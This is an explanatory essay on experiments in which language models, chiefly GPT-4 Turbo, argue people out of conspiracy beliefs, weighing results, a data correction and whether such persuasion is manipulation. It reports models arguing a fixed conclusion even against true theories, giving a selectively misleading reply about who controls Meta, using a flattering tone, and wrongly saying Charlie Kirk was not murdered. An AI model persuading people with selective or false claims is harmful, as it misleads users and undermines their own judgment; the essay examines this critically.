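# AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, and what makes persuasion legitimate

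## What question do these experiments raise?

Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which people who believe a conspiracy theory discuss it in writing with an AI that argues against it. In the first, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. The AI answered that evidence with counterevidence over three rounds of messages, which took a little more than eight minutes on average. Participants rated the theory before and after in belief points, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The ratings fell by about 20 percent, and Costello and colleagues kept that figure when they corrected their data in September 2026.

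The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a system trained on text that can hold a written conversation. GPT-4 Turbo composed each reply on the spot, which matters because people who share a theory often hold it for different reasons. One person who doubts the moon landings may cite the flag that seems to wave where there is no wind, and another may cite something else. (The model in a later experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), explained that a rod along the top edge held the flag out.) The theory that a participant names and then discusses is called the focal belief, and a conversation in which the model is instructed to argue against it is called a debunking dialogue.

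These dialogues resemble ordinary argument, in which someone gives their reasons, hears a reply, and thinks again. But the researchers had also instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the person it was talking to. Whether a debunking dialogue is respectful reasoning or well-meant manipulation is an ethical question, and the answer depends partly on what conspiracy theories are and why people hold on to them.

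### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Roughly, a conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret plot of powerful people. In *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, Douglas and Sutton (2023) define it more strictly as the belief that at least two parties have secretly worked together to bring something about, where the plot is of public interest but not public knowledge. The public-interest condition excludes surprise birthday parties, which are conspiracies in the dictionary sense. The public-knowledge condition excludes accepted facts about conspiracies, so believing that al-Qaeda secretly planned the attacks of September 11, 2001 does not count as believing a conspiracy theory, while believing that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad planned them does.

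Under this definition, a conspiracy theory can be true. Douglas and Sutton claim only that conspiracy theories as a class are more likely to be false than other beliefs. A secret plot leaves less evidence than a public decision. The more people a theory implicates, and the longer they supposedly kept quiet, the more likely it is that one of them would have revealed something.

Some conspiracies did happen. The CIA acknowledged in Senate testimony (1977) that from 1953 to 1964 it ran Project MKULTRA, a closely held programme that included research on drugs and behaviour modification. In 1977 the heads of major tobacco companies met secretly to plan how to sustain public doubt about whether smoking causes disease. On Douglas and Sutton's definition, a suspicion about MKULTRA stopped being a conspiracy theory once the public accepted it, which is a slightly odd result. Costello and colleagues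 treated it as a true conspiracy theory.

Some conspiracy theories are true, which complicates the ethics of arguing against them. About 1 percent of participants in the 2024 experiment named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as MKULTRA. The model had the same instructions in those conversations as in all the others. Telling a model to argue against whatever theory a person believes is therefore different from telling it to lead that person towards the truth, even if the two nearly always coincide when most of the theories are false.

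### Why evidence seemed unlikely to work

Before these experiments, many psychologists would have predicted that the conversations would fail. The best-known reason is that conspiracy theories are thought to appeal to psychological needs. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) sorts the relevant motives into epistemic ones (wanting to understand events and be certain about them), existential ones (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social ones (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). People who feel anxious or powerless are more drawn to conspiracy theories, and in experiments belief rises when people feel unable to control outcomes. *Belief in conspiracy theories* (van Prooijen and Douglas, 2018) goes further and attributes such beliefs to negative emotions rather than rational deliberation.

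A related explanation is motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Douglas and Sutton note that in the United States, Democrats tend to believe that Republicans commit electoral fraud, and Republicans tend to believe the same of Democrats. Both sides have access to much the same news, but they differ in which accusation they would like to be true.

Group identity can motivate belief in a conspiracy theory. A theory that powerful outsiders have sabotaged one's group explains why the group is doing badly without blaming the group. Douglas and colleagues report stronger conspiracy belief among members of low-status groups, people on the losing side of politics, and people who think their group is great but unappreciated by outsiders. Giving up the theory may then feel like letting the group down.

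Conspiracy theories also contain a defence against refutation. If the plotters are hiding the truth, missing evidence is to be expected, and anyone who presents counterevidence may be working for them.

These accounts suggest that a belief which meets a need will outlast the evidence for it, because refuting the evidence does not remove the need. Much of the research on this is correlational. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, ran one of the few large tests over time, using four yearly surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. People whose needs for control, belonging, self-esteem and meaning were less satisfied tended to believe more in conspiracies. But when the researchers followed the same individuals from year to year, the effects were small and inconsistent. A fall in someone's sense of control or belonging came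 before a rise in conspiracy belief, as the accounts predict, but so did a rise in their sense that life had meaning. The survey also measured conspiracy belief with a single statement, about whether official versions of major world events often hide the truth.

Even if anxiety or group loyalty draws people to a conspiracy theory, it doesn't follow that the same motive keeps them believing when they hear a good objection. Someone might adopt a belief for comfort and still drop it on learning that its main evidence is mistaken. Studies of these needs mostly examine who believes conspiracy theories and when. They provide much less evidence about how believers respond to a strong reply to their own reasons, which is what a debunking dialogue tests.

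The dispute over whether conspiracy believers respond to evidence matters for ethics as well as psychology, because evidence can be a respectful means of persuasion only for people it can influence. If believers were closed to evidence, anything that changed their minds would have to work in another way, such as through reassurance, flattery or social pressure, and it would be hard to call that reasoning with them.

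### The record of earlier corrections

The results of earlier attempts seemed to support the pessimists. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average effect was *g* = 0.16, so treated and untreated groups differed by 0.16 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is less conspiratorial than about 56 percent of untreated people, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Stasielowicz compared this to dimming a light instead of switching it off, and added that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking.

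Even the small average effect calls for some caution. Stasielowicz rated 82 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because it is hard to hide an experiment's purpose from people reading arguments against a conspiracy theory. Few studies checked whether the change lasted beyond the session.

An earlier review is less encouraging about factual argument. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) examined 25 studies in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* and concluded that most interventions did not work. Rational counterarguments had effects of between 0.13 and 0.27 standard deviations, and appeals to empathy had smaller effects. The largest effects, of about 0.9 and 1.3, came from "inoculation", in which people read a refutation before they encounter the theory, so it is little use to someone who already believes it. Inoculation was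 also much less effective when experimenters warned participants about it in advance, which is a problem if one thinks people should know when somebody is trying to persuade them.

Stasielowicz, by contrast, found that checking specific factual claims worked better than most alternatives. The two reviews probably disagree less than they appear to. In O'Mahony and colleagues' review, the weak results for counterarguments came from questionnaires about conspiracy thinking in general, while the strong results for inoculation came from questions about particular theories. Stasielowicz found larger effects where the arguments addressed the same beliefs that the questionnaire measured. An argument about vaccines may well change what someone thinks about vaccines without changing their view of a secret world government, and a general questionnaire would then show almost no effect. O'Mahony and colleagues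 also had only a handful of studies of each method.

People who strongly believe conspiracy theories are hard to recruit, and Douglas and Sutton note that researchers have often had to base theories about entrenched belief on participants whose attitudes range from dismissive to mildly sympathetic. Most interventions also did not respond to each participant's own views, since everyone in a condition typically read the same text.

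So the poor record could mean that believers resist evidence, or that hardly anyone had shown them evidence that addressed their own reasons. Costello and colleagues set out to test the second explanation. Committed believers have often learned a lot about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has never heard of the document or photograph they cite. A language model can draw on material about almost any of these theories to answer the particular claim. This ability made the experiment worth running, and it is also a large part of what makes the experiment ethically interesting.

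### Persuasion, manipulation and respect

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that they can assess. It is the standard example of respectful influence because the listener decides whether to accept the reasons, and can reject bad ones and keep their belief. A working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that people usually think wrongs its target. A familiar example is using someone's guilt to get a loan from them.

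Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and much everyday influence is hard to classify. For example, a charity may tell one child's true story because it knows that statistics don't move donors. The story gives people a real reason to donate, but the charity chose it for its emotional effect.

Costello and colleagues describe what their model did as "AI-based rational persuasion". There is a good case for the label, because the conversations consisted largely of facts and arguments, but three features of the set-up give reason to hesitate before accepting it.

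One concern is that the researchers fixed the conclusion before the participant wrote a word, and instructed the model to argue for it rather than find out who was right. A barrister who argues for an acquittal does not manipulate the jury by doing so, but the jury knows the barrister's role and hears another barrister argue the opposite side. Participants in the 2024 experiment knew that they were talking to an AI, but according to the 2026 paper by the same researchers, they had been led to regard it as neutral. Only the participants themselves argued the other side.

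The AI also knows more than the participant. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues observe that even a well-informed human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence against the theories people might name. The definition of rational persuasion requires evidence that the listener *can assess*, and participants can only partly assess what the AI tells them. They can see at once that a rod would explain why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave, but during the eight-minute conversation they mostly have to take it on trust that there was a rod. Patients and students are in much the same position, though, and if a gap in knowledge were enough for manipulation, most teaching would be manipulative. Whether persuasion is manipulative seems to depend on how the better-informed party uses the gap.

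The remaining feature is the fit between argument and listener. A message can be tailored to a person's reasons, by answering the particular evidence and arguments they have given, or to their traits, such as age, politics or personality. Answering someone's reasons seems to take them seriously, and is arguably more polite than handing them a standard leaflet that ignores what they said. Choosing words to suit an anxious personality is more worrying, because it could work just as well for a bad argument. The model in the 2024 experiment received the participant's written reasons and belief rating, so the tailoring it was instructed to do was mainly to reasons.

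None of these features alone determines whether the persuasion is legitimate, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A comparison with a control group can show whether the method works. Whether it is honest depends on whether the claims are accurate, whether together they give a fair picture, and whether people understand what they are talking to. Whether it is respectful depends on how it treats people's capacity to judge for themselves.

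Persuasion can work without being honest or without reasoning with the other person. A debunker who forges a document may rid someone of a false belief, but does so dishonestly. A relative who recites accurate statistics all evening until someone agrees out of exhaustion has told no lies, but hasn't reasoned with them. The hard case is a debunking dialogue that weakens a false belief using only accurate, relevant claims. It is effective and seems honest, but one can still ask whether the person was reasoned with or just moved to a lower belief rating.

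## What did the original experiment do and find?

Costello and colleagues ran two studies in 2024, one in January and one in February and March, with American adults they recruited online and paid. Each participant gave a numerical rating twice, and the main result is how much that rating changed. The meaning of the change depends on what participants were rating and what they did in between.

### From a written belief to a rating

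Participants in Study 1 first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire, along with three conspiracies that really happened. After a distracting task, they described a conspiracy theory they found "credible and compelling". They then explained what evidence or events had first convinced them, and how they interpreted that evidence in relation to the accepted explanation.

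GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's description into one sentence, and the participant rated how confident they were that the sentence was true. This gave everyone a clear statement to rate before and after the conversation, but it also meant that they rated the AI's wording of their belief. In Study 2, about 91 percent of participants accepted the summary as accurate, and the researchers excluded the rest.

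The researchers also excluded people who named no conspiracy theory and people who rated their belief in theirs below 50. In the original version of the data, these exclusions left 72 percent of the 1,055 people who finished the opening questions of Study 1. The results therefore describe people who at least leaned towards a theory, some only slightly.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue. The model was given the person's reasons and rating but could not search the web, so its facts came from its training. The other 40 percent had a similarly structured chat with the AI about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again.

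The control chats matter because the researchers had kept only people with ratings in the upper half of the scale, and some of them would have given a lower rating the second time anyway. Someone who picks 70 on a whim may well pick 60 half an hour later. Comparing the two groups removes that drift, along with any effect of chatting with an AI about any topic. It doesn't remove the effect of participants guessing what the researchers want, because people who have just read several long messages against their theory can probably guess that more easily than people who have been discussing cats.

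Study 2 repeated the procedure with a few changes. Costello and colleagues dropped the opening questionnaire, in case its list of 15 theories had suggested ideas to participants. They reworded the main question to describe secret plots and mention only that "some people" call such accounts conspiracy theories. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to use a chatbot to write their answers.

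### A sample conversation

The researchers also built a public website, debunkbot.com, where anyone can try a version of the method. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) publishes the website's instructions to the model and describes a conversation with it. The instructions describe the user's theory as an "epistemically fraught belief" and tell the model to persuade the user to abandon it, using simple language and arguments based on the user's own reasoning.

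Dollman raised the theory that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory, and pointed out how close the Wuhan virology institute was to the first outbreak. The model first welcomed Dollman's openness to other perspectives and granted that it was natural to question such coincidences. It began its second message by acknowledging Dollman's points about trust in large organisations and possible bias among scientists, and its third by thanking Dollman for being candid. Dollman found the tone "faux-friendly" and the model a little evasive about particulars. Late in the conversation, Dollman asked for the strongest single piece of evidence against the theory, and got the most convincing answer so far.

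This is roughly how tailoring to reasons works in practice. Dollman thought the model did it too readily, letting the believer choose the topics and responding to one point after another. The example also shows a problem with fixing the conclusion in advance. The virus's origin is still disputed, and some intelligence agencies think a laboratory accident is the more likely explanation, yet the website's template labeled the hypothesis "epistemically fraught" before the conversation began.

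Some people liked the approach much more than Dollman did. One participant in the experiment, discussing the Illuminati, told the model that this was the first response they'd had that "made real, logical, sense".

Most of the exchanges were less equal than the word "dialogue" may suggest. Taking part was perhaps more like reading a few short essays, each written in reply to a remark, than arguing with a friend. The model's messages in the experiment were often hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. On the website, most of the model's messages were over 400 words long, while most of the users' messages were under 50.

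### How far beliefs moved

The overall fall of about 20 percent held after the correction. The other results below come from the original 2024 version, so their exact values may change a little.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, original version | 774 | 1,553 |
| Participants, corrected version | 748 | 1,346 |
| Fall beyond the control group, in belief points (original) | 16.8 | 12.3 |
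| 95 percent confidence interval (original) | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fall after a debunking dialogue (original) | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall after a control chat (original) | 1.0% | 2.9% |

These effects are large for this field. The difference in Study 1 was 1.15 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 in Stasielowicz's review. However, many of the earlier studies measured conspiracy thinking in general.

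Even after the 20 percent fall, the average believer still leaned towards believing their theory, though less confidently. The percentages imply that the average rating in the debunking group of Study 1 went from a little over 80 to around 65, which lies between "uncertain" and "probably true". In the original data, 27.4 percent of that group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

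The modest size of the change arguably suggests that the dialogues respected participants. Someone who has believed something for years and then hears one strong reply has reason to become less sure, but not necessarily to drop the belief immediately. If everyone's belief had fallen from 80 to 5 in eight minutes, it would be natural to suspect that the model was using something besides good arguments.

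Costello and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their unusual measure of belief, which used an AI's summary of each person's theory. For 303 people in Study 1, the focal belief closely matched an item on the opening questionnaire, which they answered before writing about their theory. Their ratings of that item fell by 12.0 points more than the control group's, so the effect does not depend on the AI's summary. The difference was 11.0 points in another sample from a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention.

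The effect was also fairly even across topics. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common types and found a significant fall in belief for all but one. Belief fell even where one might have expected political loyalty to keep people from accepting the evidence. The difference from the control group was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

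How much a belief mattered to someone made more difference. Participants rated how important the theory was to their view of the world, and among those who chose the highest rating the effect was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.3 to 11.4). This gives some support to the pessimists described earlier, since beliefs that a person relies on more should be harder to change. But people who endorsed nearly every theory on the questionnaire still moved by 9.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that committed conspiracy believers are closed to all argument.

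The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and among people who trusted institutions. That makes sense if participants had to take many of the model's facts on trust.

An average fall in belief can hide people whose belief rose. Dollman analysed data from people who used the public website and found that 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The most common pattern was to answer 100 both before and after the dialogue. These figures can't measure the dialogue's effect, because the website had no control group and its users were mostly highly educated Democrats who had chosen to try it. Some were obviously joking, including a few who claimed to believe that birds aren't real. Even so, the figures show that certainty did not fall by about the same amount for everyone.

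### Other theories and intended behaviour

In Study 1, participants answered the questionnaire about well-known conspiracy theories again after the conversation. Excluding any theory they had just discussed, average belief in the original data fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that people had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 after a control chat. The control group was needed because about a third of the 9.4-point fall happened without any debunking.

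A conversation about one theory seems to have made people slightly more sceptical of others. This is welcome because all 15 theories on the questionnaire were false, but it would be less welcome if people simply came to trust official accounts more in general.

Study 2 also measured what people intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, they were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, by 0.39 standard deviations in the original data, and more willing to ignore or argue against people who believed it, by 0.42. Their interest in joining a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but not significantly, and few had wanted to protest beforehand. It's not obvious that the second result is an improvement, because ignoring someone and arguing with them are very different ways to treat a person who holds a belief you held before the dialogue.

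Some of the behavioural measures failed. An early version of the protest question did not specify whether the protest was for or against the theory, and the researchers discarded the answers. They also had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, to see who would sign. When crowd workers later judged 404 of the petitions, they classed only 199 as opposing the theory, and the researchers discarded this measure too. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens. Since the model could fail at a task that looks easier than the dialogues, the accuracy of its arguments in them can't be taken for granted.

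### Were the model's claims true?

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess every claim in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main groups of theories. Of the 128 claims, the fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias in any of them.

This is a good result, and better than many people would have expected of a language model in early 2024. But 128 claims are a small sample from well over a thousand debunking dialogues. Even if the claims had been sampled at random, finding no false ones among 128 would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the claims came in clusters from a few conversations that the researchers had picked as representative. The researchers also cited a test in which GPT-4 Turbo introduced invented claims only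 2.5 percent of the time when summarising text. Summarising is probably easier, because the prompt contains the source text, whereas in the dialogues the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

Checking each claim separately also can't detect a misleading selection. Someone can create a false impression with only true statements by choosing which ones to make, which philosophers call paltering. Instructions to argue for one side could easily lead a model to leave out evidence for the other.

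The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* contains an example near this line. A participant who believed that Jews control the media discussed it with the debunking chatbot, which replied that Meta, which owns Facebook, is publicly traded and that institutional investors and a board control it, rather than Mark Zuckerberg alone. The participant's belief fell from 89 to 20.

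The theory is false and antisemitic, and the participant ended much closer to the truth. But Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta. A fact-checker could mark "publicly traded" and "has a board" as true, and the reply would still give a poor idea of who runs the company. The reply could have made the better argument that one Jewish executive is no evidence of a Jewish plot. If the weaker argument persuaded the participant, they reached a true conclusion partly for a bad reason, and neither the fall in belief nor a count of false statements would reveal that.

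### When the theory was true

The most direct way to test whether the method favours the truth would be to try it on people whose conspiracy beliefs are true. The 2024 experiment did this accidentally, on a small scale. GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of the theories in Study 2, and the researchers found that the 1.2 percent it classed as highly plausible all concerned real events. These included MKULTRA and the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which the US government misrepresented a naval clash off Vietnam.

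Among these participants, belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group in the original data. They made up only 1.2 percent of Study 2, about twenty people, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. It would be encouraging if people had resisted the model when it argued for a falsehood, but this result is too imprecise to show that. The model could have greatly weakened their true beliefs or greatly strengthened them.

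Costello and colleagues also reported that the effect on true theories differed significantly from the effect on the others, by 20.6 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 33.1. This interval is much narrower than the one for true theories alone, although both estimates depend on the same twenty or so people and subtracting one estimate from another does not normally make it more certain. The narrower interval presumably comes from a statistical model that used the whole sample to estimate how much individual ratings vary, which is reasonable only if these few people's ratings varied about as much as everyone else's.

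Somewhat better evidence comes from the theories that were neither clearly true nor wildly implausible. A further 5.9 percent of participants named theories in the next most plausible group, a mixture of true claims and harmless ones. Their belief fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. For the 30 percent of theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated least plausible, belief fell by 16.3 points. So the dialogue seems to have worked better on less plausible theories, as we would expect if the method has a truth advantage, meaning that it works better for true conclusions than for false ones. But participants weren't assigned to their theories at random, and people who believe plausible theories may differ in many other ways from people who believe implausible ones.

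The opening questionnaire also included three true conspiracies. After a debunking dialogue, participants became slightly better at telling the true items from the false ones, by 1.5 points, but the interval around this estimate just includes zero. There is no sign that the dialogues made people reject true and false conspiracies alike.

### The correction

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the publisher of *Science*, awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. In May the researchers told the journal they had found problems with the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Science* then published an expression of concern, which warns readers that a journal is looking into a paper but does not retract it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the expression of concern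 among the news of the week ending 13 June.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The researchers' code had not applied the participant screening rules as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. As a result, other people had trouble reproducing some of the exact values in the paper.

A careful reader could have noticed part of the problem earlier. In the abstract of the accepted manuscript, Costello and colleagues reported a total of 2,190 participants, but the 774 and 1,553 in their methods section add up to 2,327.

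On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues released a corrected archive with 748 participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Nearly all of the reduction in participants is in Study 2. Of the 2,094 participants in total, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The researchers also documented which attempt they kept when someone had taken part more than once.

The paper describes its main analysis as using robust standard errors, which allow for some people's answers being less predictable than others'. But the original code used ordinary standard errors, and the corrected analysis follows the code. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated size of the effect.

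The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their updated abstract still reports that the effect persisted after two months, that it extended to unrelated theories, and that participants' intentions changed. In June *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis, and it is unclear whether the journal has since published a formal correction.

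Researchers aren't the most neutral judges of whether their own errors matter, but this team has released the data and code others need to check. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is more reassuring, because a merging error in one team's files can't explain an effect that another team finds with its own participants. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper, which would probably have caught these mistakes two years sooner.

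## Does the effect last, and does it hold for other beliefs?

Participants in the 2024 experiment gave their second rating minutes after reading several long messages against their theory. A lower rating at that point could mean they had changed their minds, or only that the messages were still fresh in their memory. So Costello and colleagues asked the people from Study 1 to rate the same sentence again 10 days and two months later.

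### Two months later

Of the 774 participants, 631 replied at 10 days and 529 at two months. Their average rating stayed close to its level at the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, and the confidence interval excludes a change of more than about 2.3 points in either direction. The effect on other theories also lasted. For well-known theories that people had believed at the start, the debunking and control groups still differed by 5.3 points. These values come from the original version of the data.

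By two months, almost a third of the participants had dropped out. The dropout rate was nearly the same in both groups, and in the debunking group, those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. This somewhat reduces the concern about biased dropout, but people persuaded by the model might still have been more likely to return than people annoyed by it. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that everyone missing had returned to their original rating. The effect was still 12.7 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 15.9.

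This is a harsh assumption, so the result supports the method. But it's unclear which follow-up the check covers. The researchers put the missing share at 14 percent, which is closer to the dropout at 10 days (16 percent) than at two months (32 percent). As a rough worst case, if the 16.8-point effect held fully for those who stayed and vanished for the 32 percent who left, the average effect at two months would be about 11 points. That would still be a large effect for this field. The researchers did not follow up Study 2, where the initial effect was smaller.

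### Antisemitic theories

If attachment to a group or a prejudice protects a belief from evidence, antisemitic conspiracy theories should be among the hardest to shift. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 American adults who rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above the midpoint of the scale. They were about half of those who completed the survey. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

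Each participant explained the theory they had rated highest and then talked with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either about that theory or, in the control group, about working from home. The researchers told the model to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scold people. Belief fell 13.1 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, an effect between those found in the two 2024 studies.

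Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied widely. In the study's version of the "Great Replacement" theory, Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population. Sixty percent of the claims supporting this theory were each made by only one participant, so a leaflet answering the most common claims would have missed most of what people cited.

Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews, again on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the dialogue made no significant difference. But among the 266 participants who had started below 50, the rating rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's initial attitude, so this result is less likely to be due to chance, although 266 people split over three conditions is a small sample.

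About five weeks later, 896 participants returned. The debunking group's average belief was 82.3 before the dialogue, 67.4 straight after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up, so four-fifths of the fall remained. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49 percent of the effect survived, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up.

The two figures differ largely because the control group's ratings also drifted down, as expected among people selected for their high ratings. The 2024 follow-up's main claim, that ratings did not change after the conversation, does not rule out a similar drift in its control group. If the control group's ratings fell while the debunking group's stayed level, the effect shrank, because it is measured by the gap between the two groups.

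It is less clear whether the change in attitudes lasted. The same method suggests that 53 percent of it remained at follow-up, but among participants who were initially unfavourable, a simple comparison of the groups at that point showed a significant difference only in belief, not in attitudes.

### Theories a few days old

The theories in the 2024 experiment were mostly old, and decades of investigation had produced plenty of material for the model to use. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method on theories only days old. They ran one experiment between 3 and 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The samples contained 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial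 or borderline conspiratorial views of the event.

The models, two versions of Google's Gemini, were trained before the events, so the researchers added a summary of the news reports to the instructions. It marked which claims investigators had confirmed or refuted and which remained open. Some participants instead debated cats and dogs with the model. Others read a fixed list of 15 checked facts about the event, with sources.

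Compared with the control group, the dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after Kirk's killing, about half the size of the effects reported in 2024. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact sheet did, so the fact sheet alone seems to have lowered belief by only about a point. This suggests that responding to what a person has said is much more effective than only giving them the facts, although a conversation of at least five rounds also takes more time and attention than reading a list.

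The Trump comparison is less secure than the Kirk one. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking condition, compared with 3 in the control chat and none in the fact-sheet group. The researchers counted all of them as unchanged. After a stricter check, which discards the most extreme results from the groups with fewer dropouts, they could no longer be sure that the dialogue worked better than the fact sheet. The Kirk results passed the same check.

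In these experiments, a fall in belief was also less clearly an improvement. For example, agreement that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attempt on Trump fell by 7.6 points, but nobody knew the gunman's motive at the time, so a person who agreed was not obviously wrong. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Leaving these conversations out made little difference to the immediate results, but the errors are a reason not to assume that the near-perfect accuracy score from 2024 applies to other models or to breaking news.

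The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police caught a second gunman on Trump's property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had been through a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. In the Kirk follow-up, the researchers asked 872 participants about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. The earlier dialogue made no detectable difference to their beliefs about it (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

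These surveys covered new events, so they don't contradict the two-month result from 2024. Someone could keep their new view of Kirk's death and still suspect a plot in Michigan. But the surveys do cast some doubt on the more ambitious hope that one conversation makes people better at judging the next theory they hear.

### Who has repeated the result

Most of the replications come from overlapping groups of researchers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand all worked on the experiments about antisemitism and unfolding events, and on a study of Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports that study as another success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues closely repeated their original procedure in two more American samples of 1,290 and 903 people, using a newer model, GPT-5.2, in the second, and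 again found a substantial fall in belief. Because the teams overlap, the studies may share weaknesses, such as relying on the same recruitment platform and the same way of measuring belief.

Nyhan's two experiments at Dartmouth are independent, but Retraction Watch gave no sample sizes or effect sizes for them.

The most detailed independent test is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in the Netherlands and Germany. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and asked them to discuss a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control chat. Twelve percent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, against fewer than 1 percent of the control group. The researchers suspected that beliefs about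 one's own health would be harder to change than beliefs about events like the Kennedy assassination, and the smaller effect is consistent with that.

Ballot and colleagues told a third group that they were talking to a human, either a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to the AI's replies. Belief fell by 13.8 points in this group, nearly twice as much as when people knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI.

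Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which left the more trusting participants. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had found no meaningful difference between the two labels, though it covered a wider range of theories.

All of these experiments found an immediate fall in belief, which is impressive given that they covered five topics and used models from three companies. But experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, and all the participants were American or British. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the method works elsewhere, such as in countries where people have better reason to think that officials lie to them.

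### Paid volunteers and polite answers

The participants were also people who take online surveys for money, so unlike most believers, they had a reason to read the model's messages to the end. Costello and colleagues admit that few entrenched believers are likely to seek out a debunking chatbot. The experiments therefore measure what happens when a conversation takes place, but provide little evidence about how many people would agree to have one.

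It is also unclear how well the method would work on the most committed believers. In the 2024 study, participants who called their theory extremely important still came to believe it slightly less. In newer work, Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect in the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories, whereas Hopkins and colleagues found the largest falls in belief among the firmest election deniers. We can infer little from either result about people who run a group or channel devoted to a theory and might lose friends or income by giving it up.

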